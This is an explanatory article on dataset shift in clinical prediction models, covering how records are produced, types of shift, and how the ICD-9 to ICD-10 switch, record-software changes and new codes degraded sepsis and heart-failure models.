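# Dataset shift in electronic health records: changing codes, patients and measuring devices

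## What is dataset shift, and how does a patient's condition become data?

Dataset shift is a difference in distribution between the data that developers used to build a model and the data that people now use it on. A distribution is how often each value, and each combination of values, occurs. The term comes from machine learning, where a program derives a rule from examples instead of following one that a person wrote. In medicine, the rule usually estimates a risk, such as the chance that a patient on a ward will develop sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection) or that a healthy person will have a heart attack in the next ten years. Developers fit the model to the electronic records of past patients whose outcomes they know. Hospitals then use it to predict outcomes for new patients, and those predictions can be trusted only as far as the new records resemble the old ones.

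Dataset shift can happen quickly. In April 2020, the University of Michigan Hospital switched off a sepsis alert made by the software company Epic Systems because it was producing spurious alerts. In *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021) attribute the failure to the COVID-19 pandemic, which had changed the hospital's mix of patients and therefore the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis. They call this an extreme example. Most shifts are less obvious, and many start with changes in how patients' conditions are recorded rather than in the patients themselves.

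### From a patient to a record

A hypothetical 70-year-old woman comes to an emergency department at three in the morning with a fever and fast breathing. The doctor suspects sepsis and orders a test for blood lactate, which tends to rise in severe infection. A laboratory analyser returns 2.4 millimoles per litre. The doctor treats her for pneumonia, and after she goes home a coder reads the notes and picks codes for her diagnoses from the International Classification of Diseases (ICD), which exists for statistics and billing. The hospital's database stores the lactate result, the codes and her other data under her identifier, each with a time. *Sepsis in silico* lists demographics, procedure codes, vital signs, images, medications and physicians' notes among the contents of an electronic health record.

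Each of these steps, including the order for the test, adds information to the record besides her illness. *Estimating summary statistics for electronic health record laboratory data* notes that clinicians collect the data to care for people, so the data represent what clinicians observed and did, rather than the patient. As a result, sicker patients tend to have more data. In *Hidden in plain sight* (Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues, 2014), which studied 10,000 patients who had received anaesthetic services, those in class 4 of the anaesthetists' scale of physical status (severe, life-threatening disease) had about five times as many days with laboratory results as those in class 1 (healthy), and nearly seven times as many days with medication orders.

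The time of a test also matters. Hospitals draw routine blood early in the morning so that results are ready for the ward round, and a sample taken at another hour often means that someone is worried about the patient. According to *Using routinely collected clinical data for circadian medicine*, the time of day at which a clinician orders a test predicts death, in some cases better than the result does. The same review describes a daily rhythm in the glucose of critically ill patients that researchers first attributed to biology and later explained, at least in part, by more frequent sampling of the sicker patients. A model can learn such testing habits as easily as it learns physiology. If a hospital then changes the time of its routine blood draws, or starts to measure lactate in everyone with a fever, the model's inputs change even though the patients are the same.

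A recorded value depends on the measuring device or, in some cases, on the person doing the rating. In *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare*, Butler, Riley and colleagues (2026) point out that different raters give the same patient different scores on the Glasgow coma scale, a rating of consciousness. They also mention models that developers train on body mass index from a clinic's scales and that others then use with weights patients report themselves.

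Translating a diagnosis into a code is a further step. In the United States, Medicare required diagnoses in machine-readable form, and researchers later used these billing codes to identify who had which disease. *The Role of Electronic Health Records in Advancing Genomic Medicine* notes that problems with accuracy soon appeared. Codes also lag behind medicine. COVID-19 had no ICD-10 code until April 2020, and Butler and colleagues note that earlier cases were recorded as pneumonia or acute respiratory distress syndrome. If the woman had caught the virus that February, her record would have differed from that of an identical patient in May.

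The last step is storage. Finlayson and colleagues warn that even routine updates of record software may change the internal definition of a variable. A related problem is infrastructure shift, a difference that arises when the data pass through another pipeline, such as a live feed instead of a research database. For example, the research database contains codes that the coder added after discharge, which are not yet in the live feed while the patient is still in hospital.

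A model's inputs come only from the end of this chain, so the data can change while the patients stay the same. Patients can also change in ways the data don't show, since a temperature of 39 degrees looks the same in the database whether bacteria or a new virus caused it.

### Which part of the data changes

Let X stand for a patient's inputs (age, temperature, lactate, earlier codes) and Y for the outcome, 1 if the patient develops sepsis and 0 if not. The joint distribution P(X, Y) gives the probability of every combination of the two. Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012), in *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, define dataset shift as any case in which this joint distribution differs between the data for training and the data in use. Probability theory lets one split it in two ways:

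P(X, Y) = P(X) · P(Y | X) = P(Y) · P(X | Y)

P(X) is the mix of patients as the record describes them. P(Y | X), where the bar means "given", is the chance of sepsis for a patient with particular inputs, which is what a risk model estimates. P(Y) is the prevalence of sepsis, and P(X | Y) describes what the records of patients with and without sepsis look like.

In covariate shift, P(X) changes and P(Y | X) stays the same, as when a model built on younger patients is used on older ones. In the opening chapter of *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning* (Quiñonero-Candela, Sugiyama and colleagues, 2009), Amos Storkey gives the example of a model that predicts lung cancer from smoking habits. A public smoking ban changes how many people smoke but not the risk that comes with a given habit, so a model that has P(Y | X) right needs no correction. A model that only approximates P(Y | X) may do worse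 after the shift. A straight line through a curved relationship, for instance, can fit well where most of the original patients were and badly where the new ones are.

In label shift P(Y) changes and P(X | Y) stays the same: sepsis becomes rarer, but septic patients look as they always did. This time even a perfect model goes wrong. By Bayes' rule, the odds of sepsis for a patient with given inputs change by a fixed factor:

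new odds = old odds × (new prevalence odds ÷ old prevalence odds)

Label shift therefore also changes P(Y | X), but by the same factor for everyone. Storkey considers it easy to correct when the new prevalence is known.

Conditional shift, which many authors call concept drift, is a change in P(Y | X) itself, with no such common factor to rely on. *Developing medical imaging AI for emerging infectious diseases* observes that a model that learned the risk of death from COVID-19 before vaccination would dangerously overestimate that risk afterwards, because patients of the same age with the same scan are less likely to die. Moreno-Torres and colleagues considered this the hardest of the three shifts. They set aside changes in both factors at once, which they considered rarer still and impossible to solve at the time. Later authors disagree that such changes are rare. Butler and colleagues hold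 that joint shifts are more common than not in healthcare, and Holzinger and Colletti (2026), in *Drift Happens*, make a similar remark about data that evolve over time. The Michigan case fits their view better, since a pandemic changes the mix of patients, the prevalence and the meaning of a fever together.

In *Causality matters in medical imaging*, Castro, Walker and Glocker (2020) add a third variable to these definitions, Z, for the patient's true physical state, which nobody observes directly. The data X are an imperfect measurement of Z. Acquisition shift is a change in P(X | Z), meaning that the same patient yields different data because the device, its software or the measuring protocol differs. Castro and his co-authors wrote about scans, where the obvious case is replacing a scanner, but they suggest that similar reasoning could extend to patient records and pathology results.

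Suppose the laboratory buys a new analyser that reads 0.4 higher on every sample. A woman whose lactate would have been recorded as 2.0 now has 2.4 in her record, although her body and her risk of sepsis are the same. P(X) has moved upwards, and the chance of sepsis at a reading of 2.4 has fallen, because the patients with that reading are the ones who used to have 2.0. In terms of X and Y alone, acquisition shift therefore looks like covariate shift and conditional shift at once, and an analyst who looked only at the inputs would conclude that sicker patients had arrived.

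Butler and colleagues illustrate this with a fictional hospital where a sepsis model fails. The investigators see that the inputs differ from those at the original site, so they try importance weighting, which gives past patients more weight the more they resemble the new ones. It hardly helps, because the two hospitals use different monitors and the right remedy was to calibrate the measurements.

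| Type | What changes | What stays the same | Other names in the literature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | P(X) | P(Y \| X) | population drift, population shift |
| Label shift | P(Y) | P(X \| Y) | prior probability shift, target shift, prevalence shift |
| Conditional shift | P(Y \| X) | P(X), in the strict textbook version | concept shift, concept drift, annotation shift |
| Acquisition shift | P(X \| Z) | the patients' true state Z and their risk given Z | domain shift |

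The type of shift often cannot be identified from the data alone. Suppose a hospital sees more high lactates this month but does not yet know which patients had sepsis. More frail patients may be coming in, with the same risk at each reading as before (covariate shift), in which case the model's predictions still hold. Or sepsis may have become more common (label shift), in which case the predictions are all too low. The inputs can be identical in both cases. *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation* (2023) states the general result that, under its assumptions, data alone cannot separate label shift from covariate shift. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) notes that a single change may satisfy both definitions, which happens, for instance, when a test result settles the diagnosis outright and the disease becomes rarer. Identifying the type usually requires knowledge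 from outside the data, such as the date on which the laboratory changed its analyser.

### Abrupt, gradual and recurring change

Temporal shift is any dataset shift between an earlier and a later period at the same institution. Some shifts have a date, such as the American switch from ICD-9 to ICD-10 codes in October 2015, the introduction of a new scanner or the arrival of a pandemic. Others are gradual, as when models of cardiovascular risk lost accuracy while statins, the cholesterol-lowering drugs, came into wide use. Influenza and other seasonal diseases cause shifts that recur every year, and Finlayson and colleagues suggest either retraining the model to account for the season or using different models at different times of year. The pace of a shift determines which periods make sense to compare. Comparing data from before and after the change works when the change has a date. A winter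 peak is more naturally compared with the previous winter, and a slow trend may not show up from one month to the next.

### How to tell whether a model still works

A risk model gives each patient a score, and a hospital chooses a threshold above which the score triggers an alert. Sensitivity is the share of patients with the outcome who trigger an alert, and specificity is the share of patients without the outcome who do not trigger one. The operating point is the threshold and the resulting sensitivity and specificity. Lowering the threshold increases sensitivity but reduces specificity.

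Two further measures need no threshold. AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that the model ranks a random patient with the outcome above a random patient without it; 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Calibration is the agreement between predicted risks and observed frequencies. If a model is well calibrated, about 20 of every 100 patients with a predicted risk of 20% have the outcome. A model can do well on one measure and badly on the other. For example, halving every predicted risk from a well-calibrated model leaves the AUROC unchanged, because the patients stay in the same order, but makes the risks far too low.

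Label shift shows why the difference matters. Suppose a model has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%, and the prevalence of sepsis among 1,000 patients falls from 10% to 5%.

| | Prevalence 10% | Prevalence 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with sepsis | 100 | 50 |
| Correct alerts (80% of them) | 80 | 40 |
| Patients without sepsis | 900 | 950 |
| False alerts (10% of them) | 90 | 95 |
| All alerts | 170 | 135 |
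| Share of alerts that are correct | 47% | 30% |

The model and its sensitivity, specificity and AUROC are unchanged, because these three measures describe patients with and without sepsis separately and label shift leaves each group as it was. But nurses now answer more than two false alerts for every correct one, up from roughly one. The model is also no longer well calibrated. By the odds formula above, a patient to whom it assigns a risk of 47% now has a true risk of about 30%. A hospital that tracked only the AUROC would detect neither the extra false alerts nor the loss of calibration.

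In a model that adds up weighted inputs, the analyser that reads 0.4 too high shifts every patient's score by the same amount, so the ranking of patients stays the same. If a high lactate raises the score, the predicted risks are too high and more patients cross the threshold, which raises sensitivity and lowers specificity. The ranking gets worse only if some samples go through the old analyser and some through the new one.

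A fall in AUROC does not prove that the model has got worse. If a ward starts to admit only similar patients, they will be harder for any model to rank. Ji, Alaa and Sontag (2023), in *Large-Scale Study of Temporal Shift in Health Insurance Claims*, use a definition that avoids this problem. They fit one model to last year's data and another to this year's, test both on this year's patients, and say there is temporal shift if the newer model does better. They prefer this to comparing the distributions directly, partly because their data have over 15,000 features, far too many to estimate P(Y | X) for every combination, and partly because they can choose a performance measure that reflects clinical use.

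### Where the words come from

These terms were in use before they were applied to medicine. Storkey credits the statistician Hidetoshi Shimodaira with introducing "covariate shift" in a 2000 paper. "Dataset shift" came into use with the 2009 book, which grew out of a workshop at a 2006 machine-learning conference. The book's standard example was email spam. In 2012, Moreno-Torres and colleagues found at least half a dozen names for the general idea, as well as contradictory definitions of covariate shift. Most of these definitions kept P(Y | X) fixed, but one required it to change.

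Medical authors began using the term in earnest around 2020. Publications in 2021 included the letter on the Michigan alert in the *New England Journal of Medicine* and a review by Guo, Pfohl and colleagues, *Systematic Review of Approaches to Preserve Machine Learning Performance*, which concerned "temporal dataset shift" in clinical medicine. *Preventing dataset shift from breaking machine-learning biomarkers*, published the same year, described the problem as a mismatch between the people in a study and the people who should benefit from it.

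Medical papers also use these terms inconsistently. Castro and colleagues match "conditional shift" to a change in how a disease appears in the body, P(Z | Y), not the P(Y | X) in the table above. *Developing medical imaging AI for emerging infectious diseases* divides all shifts into "concept shift" and "data shift" and puts its vaccination example under "data shift", although the risk for a given patient changes in that example. *Automated Interpretation of Lung Sounds by Deep Learning in Children With Asthma* uses "data shift" for the mismatch and "data drift" for its gradual form.

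A careful reader can get past most of this, but one disagreement has larger consequences. In the machine-learning papers, any difference between the distributions is a dataset shift, harmful or not. Finlayson and colleagues say it occurs when a system underperforms because of the mismatch. If a hospital's patients have grown older but its model predicts as well as ever, the hospital has a dataset shift by the first definition but not by the second. Two surveys of the same hospital could therefore report very different amounts of dataset shift.

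## What happens to a model when a coding or record system is replaced?

On 1 October 2015, hospitals in the United States switched from ICD-9 to ICD-10 codes for recording diagnoses. The patients were no different from the day before, but a model trained on ICD-9 codes stopped receiving those codes. This switch is easier to study than most shifts because it has an exact date.

### From 14,500 codes to 70,000

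The American edition of ICD-9 had about 14,500 diagnosis codes, and its successor, ICD-10, has about 70,000. Both figures come from *Diagnosis Code Set General Equivalence Mappings* (2018), the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention's guide to the official tables for translating between the two. Most of the new codes add detail. ICD-9 had separate codes for stress fractures at five sites, such as the pelvis, and one code, 733.95, for every other bone. ICD-10 has a separate code for each likely site. Someone who converts an old record containing 733.95 cannot tell which bone the patient broke, so cannot know which new code is right.

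ICD-10 added detail but also dropped some distinctions, so some new codes don't lead back to a single old one. ICD-9 had seven codes for primary tuberculous infection, depending on how the laboratory had confirmed it, where ICD-10 has one. The two systems also divide obstetric conditions differently. ICD-9 classified spotting in pregnancy by episode of care (whether the woman had delivered, for example) and ICD-10 classifies it by trimester, so neither code determines the other. ICD-10 also combines some diagnoses, such as severe sepsis with septic shock, which has a single code (R65.21) but took two in ICD-9.

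The mapping between old and new codes is many-to-many, so one old code can correspond to several new ones and one new code to several old ones. *Bridging the Version Gap* (Liu and Nguyen, 2026) cites an estimate that only 24.3% of ICD-9 codes have an exact match in ICD-10.

The official tables, the General Equivalence Mappings (GEMs), list possible translations without choosing between them. The CDC guide warns that "GEMs are not crosswalks". One file is for looking up old codes and another is for looking up new ones. Each row pairs a code with one possible translation, and flags show whether the match is approximate and whether the row is an alternative or one part of a combination. Code 599.72, which meant microscopic haematuria (blood in the urine that only a microscope reveals), has three rows, for "benign essential", "asymptomatic" and "other" microscopic haematuria. The user has to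 pick one, and the information needed to pick correctly is in the patient's original notes, if anywhere. Some codes have many more possible translations, and *Laya-IsoToken* (Wang, 2026) reports up to 453 targets for a single ICD-9 code.

### How coders used the new codes

The tables describe what the codes mean, but not whether coders used them accordingly. Nelson, Yin and colleagues examined this in *An AI Method for Assessing Coding Consistency in a Large Dataset* at the Veterans Administration (VA), the US health system for former members of the armed forces. To avoid choosing between translations, they put all old and new codes that the tables link, directly or through other codes, into one cluster. If coders kept recording the same conditions as before, the total use of a cluster should have continued smoothly through October 2015, whichever of the new codes they picked. The grouping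 produced 6,707 clusters, of which 687 were common enough to study and had data for the period after the switch.

For each cluster, the researchers trained a neural network on data from 2001 to September 2015 to predict the next week's number of visits with one of its codes. The network used the previous 12 weeks and 860 other quantities, including weekly counts of laboratory tests and prescriptions. They called a cluster aberrant if the network's error after the switch was more than four times the standard deviation of its training errors. In the first week, 323 of the 687 clusters (47%) were aberrant. The disruption persisted, with a median deviation of 3.94 standard deviations over the following year. A network's errors are usually smaller on the data it was trained on than on new data, so this threshold is easier to exceed than it sounds. But manual review supported the result. In the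 published version of the study, *Are ICD codes reliable for observational studies?* (2024), reviewers found problematic changes in 66% of a random sample of clusters, with no apparent explanation for 37%.

The changes also varied widely between VA sites. Nelson and colleagues compared each site with its own past, so local differences in how common the diseases are do not explain this variation. A hospital that converted its codes perfectly could therefore still have seen the frequency of a diagnosis jump, and by a different amount than at another hospital.

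Other studies found much less disturbance. Yoon and Chow (2017), in *Comparing chronic condition rates*, studied 34 chronic conditions in a million patients of the same health system and found that most of the conditions were about as prevalent after the switch as before. *Implementation of ICD-10 in Canada* reports only very minor changes in the diseases that make up the Charlson score, a common summary of how ill a patient is. The two sets of results are compatible, and I think they differ mostly because the studies grouped codes differently.

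Yoon and Chow counted how many patients had a broad condition each year, so a patient with diabetes counts once a year, no matter how often she appears or under which diabetes code. Nelson and colleagues counted weekly visits in narrower clusters, where a change in coding habits shows up immediately.

The switch can also leave gaps in the coded data. *Challenges and recommendations for Electronic Health Records data extraction and preparation* (2025) mentions a transition in which hospitals had no legal duty to code diagnoses for a calendar year. Portugal began moving to ICD-10 in 2016, and the move went unevenly across hospitals. Coders there described a temporary fall in coding quality, according to *Why is the data quality of hospital morbidity so heterogeneous?*

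### A patient who loses a code

A logistic model, the most common kind of risk model, adds up a baseline and a weight for each input. The sum is the log-odds of the outcome, which a formula converts into a probability. Suppose the baseline is −2.5, the weight for an old heart-failure code is 1.2, and a patient has heart failure and no other relevant inputs.

| | Log-odds | Predicted risk |
|---|---|---|
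| September 2015, old code present | −2.5 + 1.2 = −1.3 | 1 ÷ (1 + e^1.3) = 21% |
| October 2015, old code gone | −2.5 | 1 ÷ (1 + e^2.5) = 8% |

The patient's heart is the same in September and October. If the model was well calibrated, about 21 of every 100 such patients will have the outcome, but in October it predicts about 8. With an alert threshold of 15%, all 100 would have triggered an alert in September and none would in October. No error message appears, because the model processes a missing code the same way as the absence of the disease.

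The model's ranking of patients also gets worse. The laboratory analyser in the previous section shifted every patient's score by the same amount, which did not change the AUROC. Here, only the scores of patients with heart failure change, and the model scores these patients as if they had never had it.

A careless conversion can cause the opposite error by assigning the heart-failure input to patients with a milder condition, which raises their predicted risk from 8% to 21%. Retraining doesn't solve the problem immediately, because a model can't learn a weight for a new code from records that don't contain it. If the model uses several years of a patient's history, the old codes remain in its input for a while, so newly diagnosed patients are affected first.

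### Sepsis models across the switch

Yang, Karstens and colleagues (2022), in *AI Gone Astray*, measured the effect on models that predict sepsis six hours ahead. They used MIMIC-IV, a public database of intensive-care patients at the Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, with about 50,000 patients from 2008 to 2019 after exclusions. The sepsis models of Epic and a smaller company, Dascena, are not public, so the team built its own from the inputs each company is known to use. Dascena's model uses age and six vital signs. Epic's uses more than 40 inputs, including chronic diagnoses, which come from ICD codes.

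For each set of inputs, the team trained a logistic regression and a recurrent neural network (which reads the hours of a patient's stay in sequence) on patients from 2008–2010. They tested both models on other patients from those years and on patients from three later periods. They then repeated the experiment with Epic's inputs, leaving out those that depended on ICD codes. The AUROCs are averages of three runs.

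| Inputs and model | 2008–2010 | 2011–2013 | 2014–2016 | 2017–2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epic's, neural network | 0.729 | 0.723 | 0.578 | 0.525 |
| Epic's without ICD codes, neural network | 0.716 | 0.731 | 0.721 | 0.671 |
| Epic's, logistic regression | 0.706 | 0.701 | 0.679 | 0.626 |
| Epic's without ICD codes, logistic regression | 0.715 | 0.702 | 0.692 | 0.633 |
| Dascena's, neural network | 0.723 | 0.726 | 0.730 | 0.707 |
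| Dascena's, logistic regression | 0.687 | 0.696 | 0.682 | 0.640 |

In the worst case, the score of the network with Epic's inputs fell from 0.729 to 0.525, barely better than chance. Without the codes, the same network's score fell by only 0.045, so the codes account for more than three quarters of the drop. When the team trained and tested the network on all years mixed together, removing the codes lowered its score only from 0.787 to 0.783.

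Yang and colleagues conclude that the switch was a major cause of the decline. That holds for the neural network but not for the logistic regression, which lost 0.08 with or without the codes. Something else caused its decline, and they point to changes in when doctors took samples for microbiology, which affect the recorded onset time of sepsis. The 2014–2016 period also includes months before and after the switch, so the experiment cannot show whether performance fell in October 2015 itself.

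These figures do not measure the commercial products, which may use the inputs differently. They also apply only if nobody retrained the model for a decade.

### Heart failure and stroke: a fall despite conversion

Lee, Yin and Zhang (2023), in *Stable clinical risk prediction against distribution shift in electronic health records*, translated the old codes before training their models, whereas the sepsis models received the new codes untranslated. They converted every ICD-9 code to ICD-10 with the official tables and kept only the first three characters, which stand for a broad category. They used US insurance claims from 1.2 million people with coronary artery disease. They matched each patient who developed heart failure or stroke with a similar one who did not (same age, sex and number of visits, among other things), and trained models to tell the two apart 90, 180 or 360 days ahead.

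The AUROC of a model trained on patients up to the end of 2013 declined slowly, then fell rapidly between October and December 2015. Converting the older codes had not removed the shift. The recorded frequencies of some categories, including chronic ischaemic heart disease, roughly doubled or more after the switch, as one would expect from the VA study. The speed of the fall is a little surprising, because a patient assessed in November 2015 still had mostly older, converted codes in her history. Either these models depend heavily on recent visits or something besides the codes changed that autumn.

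One remedy was to weight the older patients so that their code frequencies, and a compressed summary of each patient's visits, were closer to those in the first three months of ICD-10 data. This method, called importance weighting, was applied to six kinds of neural network, which were then tested on patients from 2016 onwards. Every network improved slightly. The area under the precision-recall curve, a measure that rewards finding true cases with few false alarms, rose by between 0.002 and 0.02. Accuracy stayed between 52% and 65%, in a task where guessing gets about 50%.

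A comparison with training on new data alone is more useful to a hospital in the middle of a switch. A model trained only on the three months of new data reached an AUROC of 0.58 for heart failure at 360 days, and adding the reweighted older records raised it to 0.66. This mainly shows that old records are worth keeping. Lee and colleagues present it as a success for their method, but they did not test adding the same records unweighted.

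### When the record software changes

Health records have identifiers for types of measurement as well as codes for diagnoses, and the measurement identifiers are specific to the software that stores them. In 2008 the Boston hospital replaced its intensive-care record system, CareVue, with MetaVision, and the identifier for heart rate changed from item 211 to item 220045. A model that took heart rate only from item 211 would therefore have received no heart rate data from the new system.

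Nestor, McDermott and colleagues used this change to test models in *Feature Robustness in Non-stationary Health Records* (2019), with data from 21,877 intensive-care stays in MIMIC-III, an earlier version of the same database. The models used the first 24 hours of data from a stay to predict whether the patient would die in intensive care and whether the stay would exceed three days. The public version of the database disguises all dates to protect patients, so the team needed special permission to learn the year of each stay.

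They compared four ways of representing the 181 laboratory results and vital signs:

- **Raw identifiers.** Each item number is a separate input, so CareVue's heart rate and MetaVision's have nothing to do with each other.
- **Principal components.** A standard statistical method compresses the raw inputs into 68 combinations.
- **Automatic concepts.** Software reads the name of each item and looks up matching concepts in the Unified Medical Language System, a large medical dictionary.
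- **Expert-defined concepts.** Clinical knowledge guides a manual grouping of the 181 items into 68 concepts, with units converted and values averaged. Items 211 and 220045 both become "heart rate".

They also trained the model in three ways: once on 2001–2002 data with no later updates, each year on the previous year's data, and each year on all data so far. The table gives the results for predicting death with the third method. The largest fall is the difference between the first test year, 2003, and the worst later year.

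| Model | Average AUROC, raw | Average AUROC, expert concepts | Largest fall, raw | Largest fall, expert concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.64 | 0.81 | 0.13 | 0.01 |
| Random forest | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.29 | 0.06 |
| LSTM neural network | 0.68 | 0.77 | 0.22 | 0.13 |
| GRU-D neural network | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.18 | 0.07 |

The random forest, which averages many decision trees, lost 0.29 with raw identifiers and 0.06 with expert concepts. For length of stay, the losses were 0.10 and 0.03. Retraining every year on the full history did not prevent the drop, because that history contained no MetaVision data before the change. Only GRU-D, a network designed to handle missing values, began to recover afterwards, and it did so after about two years of new data.

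The automatic methods did worse than the experts. Principal components did even worse than the raw identifiers, which makes sense because compressing the inputs doesn't connect an old item with its replacement. The dictionary method helped the logistic regression and GRU-D somewhat but did not restore the other two models' performance.

An ordinary evaluation would not have shown most of this. Researchers usually shuffle all years together before splitting them into training and test data, so the training data includes records from both systems. The random forest with raw identifiers scored 0.82 when tested this way, but averaged 0.76 on future years. With expert concepts, the gap was only about 0.02.

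However, Nestor and colleagues acknowledge that someone has to draw up the groups by hand, and that a list made for one hospital's item numbers won't work at another.

### Translating records into shared concepts

The expert groups work because the model never takes the identifiers that change as input. The same idea applies to diagnosis codes and can be implemented in several ways.

The simplest is to convert old codes to new ones and group the results. *FoMoH* (2025), a comparison of large models trained on health records, used a typical recipe for 6.7 million patients at Columbia University's medical centre:

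1. Look up the ICD-9 code in the official table.
2. If it has several ICD-10 translations, take the most frequent one.
3. If that code does not occur in the hospital's data, use its parent, a more general code.
4. If the old code is not in the table at all, drop it.

Each step after the first can lose information. If "other" is the most common kind of microscopic haematuria at a hospital, step 2 turns every old case into "other", including the benign ones. A model trained on the converted records may learn a difference between old and new patients that comes only from the conversion.

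Coarser groups of codes avoid some of these false distinctions, and losing the detail may do little harm. When Lee and colleagues cut their codes to three characters, the number of distinct codes in the 360-day heart-failure data fell from 6,629 to 1,474 and the AUROC rose. Many of the full codes were too rare for a model to learn from. Grouping won't suit every task, since a model for a rare disease may depend on the detail that grouping removes.

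Moving a model between national editions of the same classification takes similar work. *Transferability of a US claims-based machine learning model for ATTRwt-CM identification* describes moving a model for a rare heart-muscle disease from American to German data. Of 946 German codes, 721 matched an American code exactly and 119 matched on the first three characters. The researchers inspected the other 106 by hand. This left 870 codes because some partial matches ended up in a broader category.

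A translation table also cannot show whether coders changed their habits. For *High dimensional predictions of suicide risk in 4.2 million US Veterans*, researchers therefore matched the ICD-9 and ICD-10 definitions of each variable using plots of how often each code occurred over time and lists of the most-used codes. This method is slow, but it can reveal a jump in October 2015 that the table would not.

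A common data model translates codes once for a whole database. The best known is OMOP (Observational Medical Outcomes Partnership), which gives each clinical concept a standard number. According to *MedRep* (2025), OMOP covers more than nine million codes from dozens of vocabularies. A model that uses OMOP concepts does not need a new list of codes for every hospital, but it inherits any mistakes in the mapping. *External validation of existing dementia prediction models on observational health data* mentions such mistakes as a possible reason for lower performance. Coverage is also incomplete. When one large health system moved its records to OMOP, *An AI Implementation Science Study to Improve Trustworthy Data* (2025) found that only half of its ICD-9 procedure codes shared a mapping with an ICD-10 code, and some fields stayed blank.

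The newest approach uses the names of the codes. A language model turns each name into an embedding, a long list of numbers, and names with similar meanings tend to get similar numbers. The risk model takes the embedding as input instead of the code, so it can treat a new code like an old one with almost the same name, without a translation table. *KEEP* (2025) describes a variant that adds the names of the broader categories above each code, joined by the words "is a", so that the embedding also reflects the code's place in the hierarchy.

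Representing codes by their names also has limits. Two names can differ by one important word, as with "type 1" and "type 2" diabetes, and a general language model may place them close together. *GLoC-EHR* (2026) found that the raw embeddings from its language model were bunched in a few directions, and that after a standard correction they mainly encoded which concept was which, rather than how concepts relate. If coders start to use a diagnosis twice as often, no method that works from meaning alone can correct for the change.

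### What the work of 2025 and 2026 adds

Replacing codes with their names has given encouraging results. *Large Language Models are Powerful Electronic Health Record Encoders* (Hegselmann, von Arnim and colleagues; preprint 2025, journal version July 2026) did this and passed the text to general-purpose language models. Across 15 clinical prediction tasks, the resulting embeddings did about as well as a specialised model trained on health records. In the UK Biobank, a British research database that neither had been trained on, the language-model version did significantly better on some tasks. The authors attribute this partly to its ability to use codes that were missing from the specialised model's vocabulary. The study tested a move between countries rather than a change of coding system at one hospital, but unknown codes cause the same difficulty in both cases.

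Two 2026 studies deal directly with ICD versions. Their models read hospital notes and assign ICD codes, as a human coder does, so the codes are the output rather than the input. Both studies report the F1 score, which combines the share of assigned codes that are correct with the share of correct codes that the model found. A perfect score is 100%.

Liu and Nguyen trained one model on both notes with ICD-9 codes and notes with ICD-10 codes. The model takes each code as a text description, so the code's version does not matter. For ICD-10 codes that appear fewer than ten times in the database, which make up about 70% of all codes there, adding the ICD-9 notes raised F1 from 8.4% to 10.7%, a relative gain of 27% from a very low starting point. As with Lee and colleagues, the old records were still useful even though few codes match exactly between versions.

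Wang tested the harder case of the first day after a switch, when a hospital has the new code book but no notes coded with it. His model trained on ICD-9 notes and then received only the published descriptions of the ICD-10 codes. Its F1 was 62.6% on ICD-9 notes and 32.2% on ICD-10 notes from new patients, or 50.8% if only the three-character category had to be right. Translating ICD-9 predictions with the official tables scored 20.1%, because one prediction could turn into dozens of codes, and 28.7% after a step that removed competing codes for the same phrase. The tables were better for surgical procedures, and using them only where an old code had at most two translations raised the overall score from 32.2% to 32.8%. This is a little over half the 57.1% that Liu and Nguyen's model, which had trained on ICD-10 notes, reached on the full set of codes, though on a different selection of patients.

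### The move to ICD-11

The move to ICD-11 will test these methods again. The World Health Organization's *ICD11 Fact Sheet 2026* (2026) describes the classification as being in its operational phase. Unlike earlier versions, ICD-11 lets coders link two or more codes into a cluster that describes one condition, as *Postcoordination of codes in ICD-11* (Mabon, Steinum and Chute, 2022) explains. A model that treats each code as a separate input would lose these links, and it could rate a patient as sicker only because the condition was recorded in more detail.

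Coders do not yet add linked codes consistently. *ICD-11 and diabetes* reviews several trials, including Chile's 2025 pilot of 457 hospital discharges, in which 97% of the 33 errors in main diagnoses were failures to add the linked codes. In another pilot, in western China, some cases needed up to eight codes. If hospitals learn the practice at different speeds, the same patient will have one code at one hospital and several at another, and a table of equivalents won't remove that difference. WHO cautions in *ICD-11 2026 Release* (2026) that mappings help to exchange data but "do not redefine meaning".

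This evidence concerns coders. Researchers can't measure how ICD-11 affects a prediction model, as they did for the 2015 switch, until hospitals adopt it, and many countries are some way off. In the United States, the government's advisory committee on health data, NCVHS (2024), was still asking the health department to put a single office in charge of the transition. *ICD-11*, in the German medical journal Deutsches Ärzteblatt (2026), reported on 2 December 2026 that introduction in Germany was still not in sight. *Health Classifications Update #8*, from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare (2025), gives 2028 to 2031 for the switch in French hospital care. If French hospitals change over at different times within those years, a national model will have to handle ICD-10 and ICD-11 codes at the same time.

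## How do the codes change while the coding system stays in place?

How hospitals use a code can change even when the coding system stays the same. ICD-10-CM, the American edition of ICD-10, gains new codes every year, and coders take years to get used to the existing ones. Insurers stop paying for some codes, and laboratories adopt new formulas for the results they report. Each of these changes affects fewer codes than the October 2015 switch did, but they keep happening.

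### New codes

The update for fiscal year 2026 added nearly 500 codes to ICD-10-CM, according to the trade publication Physicians Practice (2026). That is less than 1% of the total, but many new codes divide an existing diagnosis, so some patients who would have received the old code now receive a new one. In October 2020, for example, separate codes for stage 3a, stage 3b and stage 3 unspecified replaced the single code for stage 3 chronic kidney disease (N18.3).

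A model's design determines how it handles an unfamiliar code. Many risk models have a fixed list of inputs, and a code outside the list has no effect on the prediction. Ji and colleagues, for instance, kept only inputs that occurred at least 100 or 300 times in their insurance data, depending on the outcome.

Reserving an input for the code in advance doesn't help much. Each step of training a logistic model changes the weight of an input by an amount proportional to

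sum over past patients of (y − p) · x

where y is the outcome (1 or 0), p is the predicted risk, and x is 1 if the patient has the code and 0 if not. For a code that no past patient has, x is always 0, so the weight never moves. If it started at zero, the code has no effect. Neural networks usually start from small random weights instead, so a new code can push the prediction in an arbitrary direction. Some developers send all unfamiliar codes to one shared "unknown" input, which gives a new code for a sprained ankle the same effect as a new code for a cancer.

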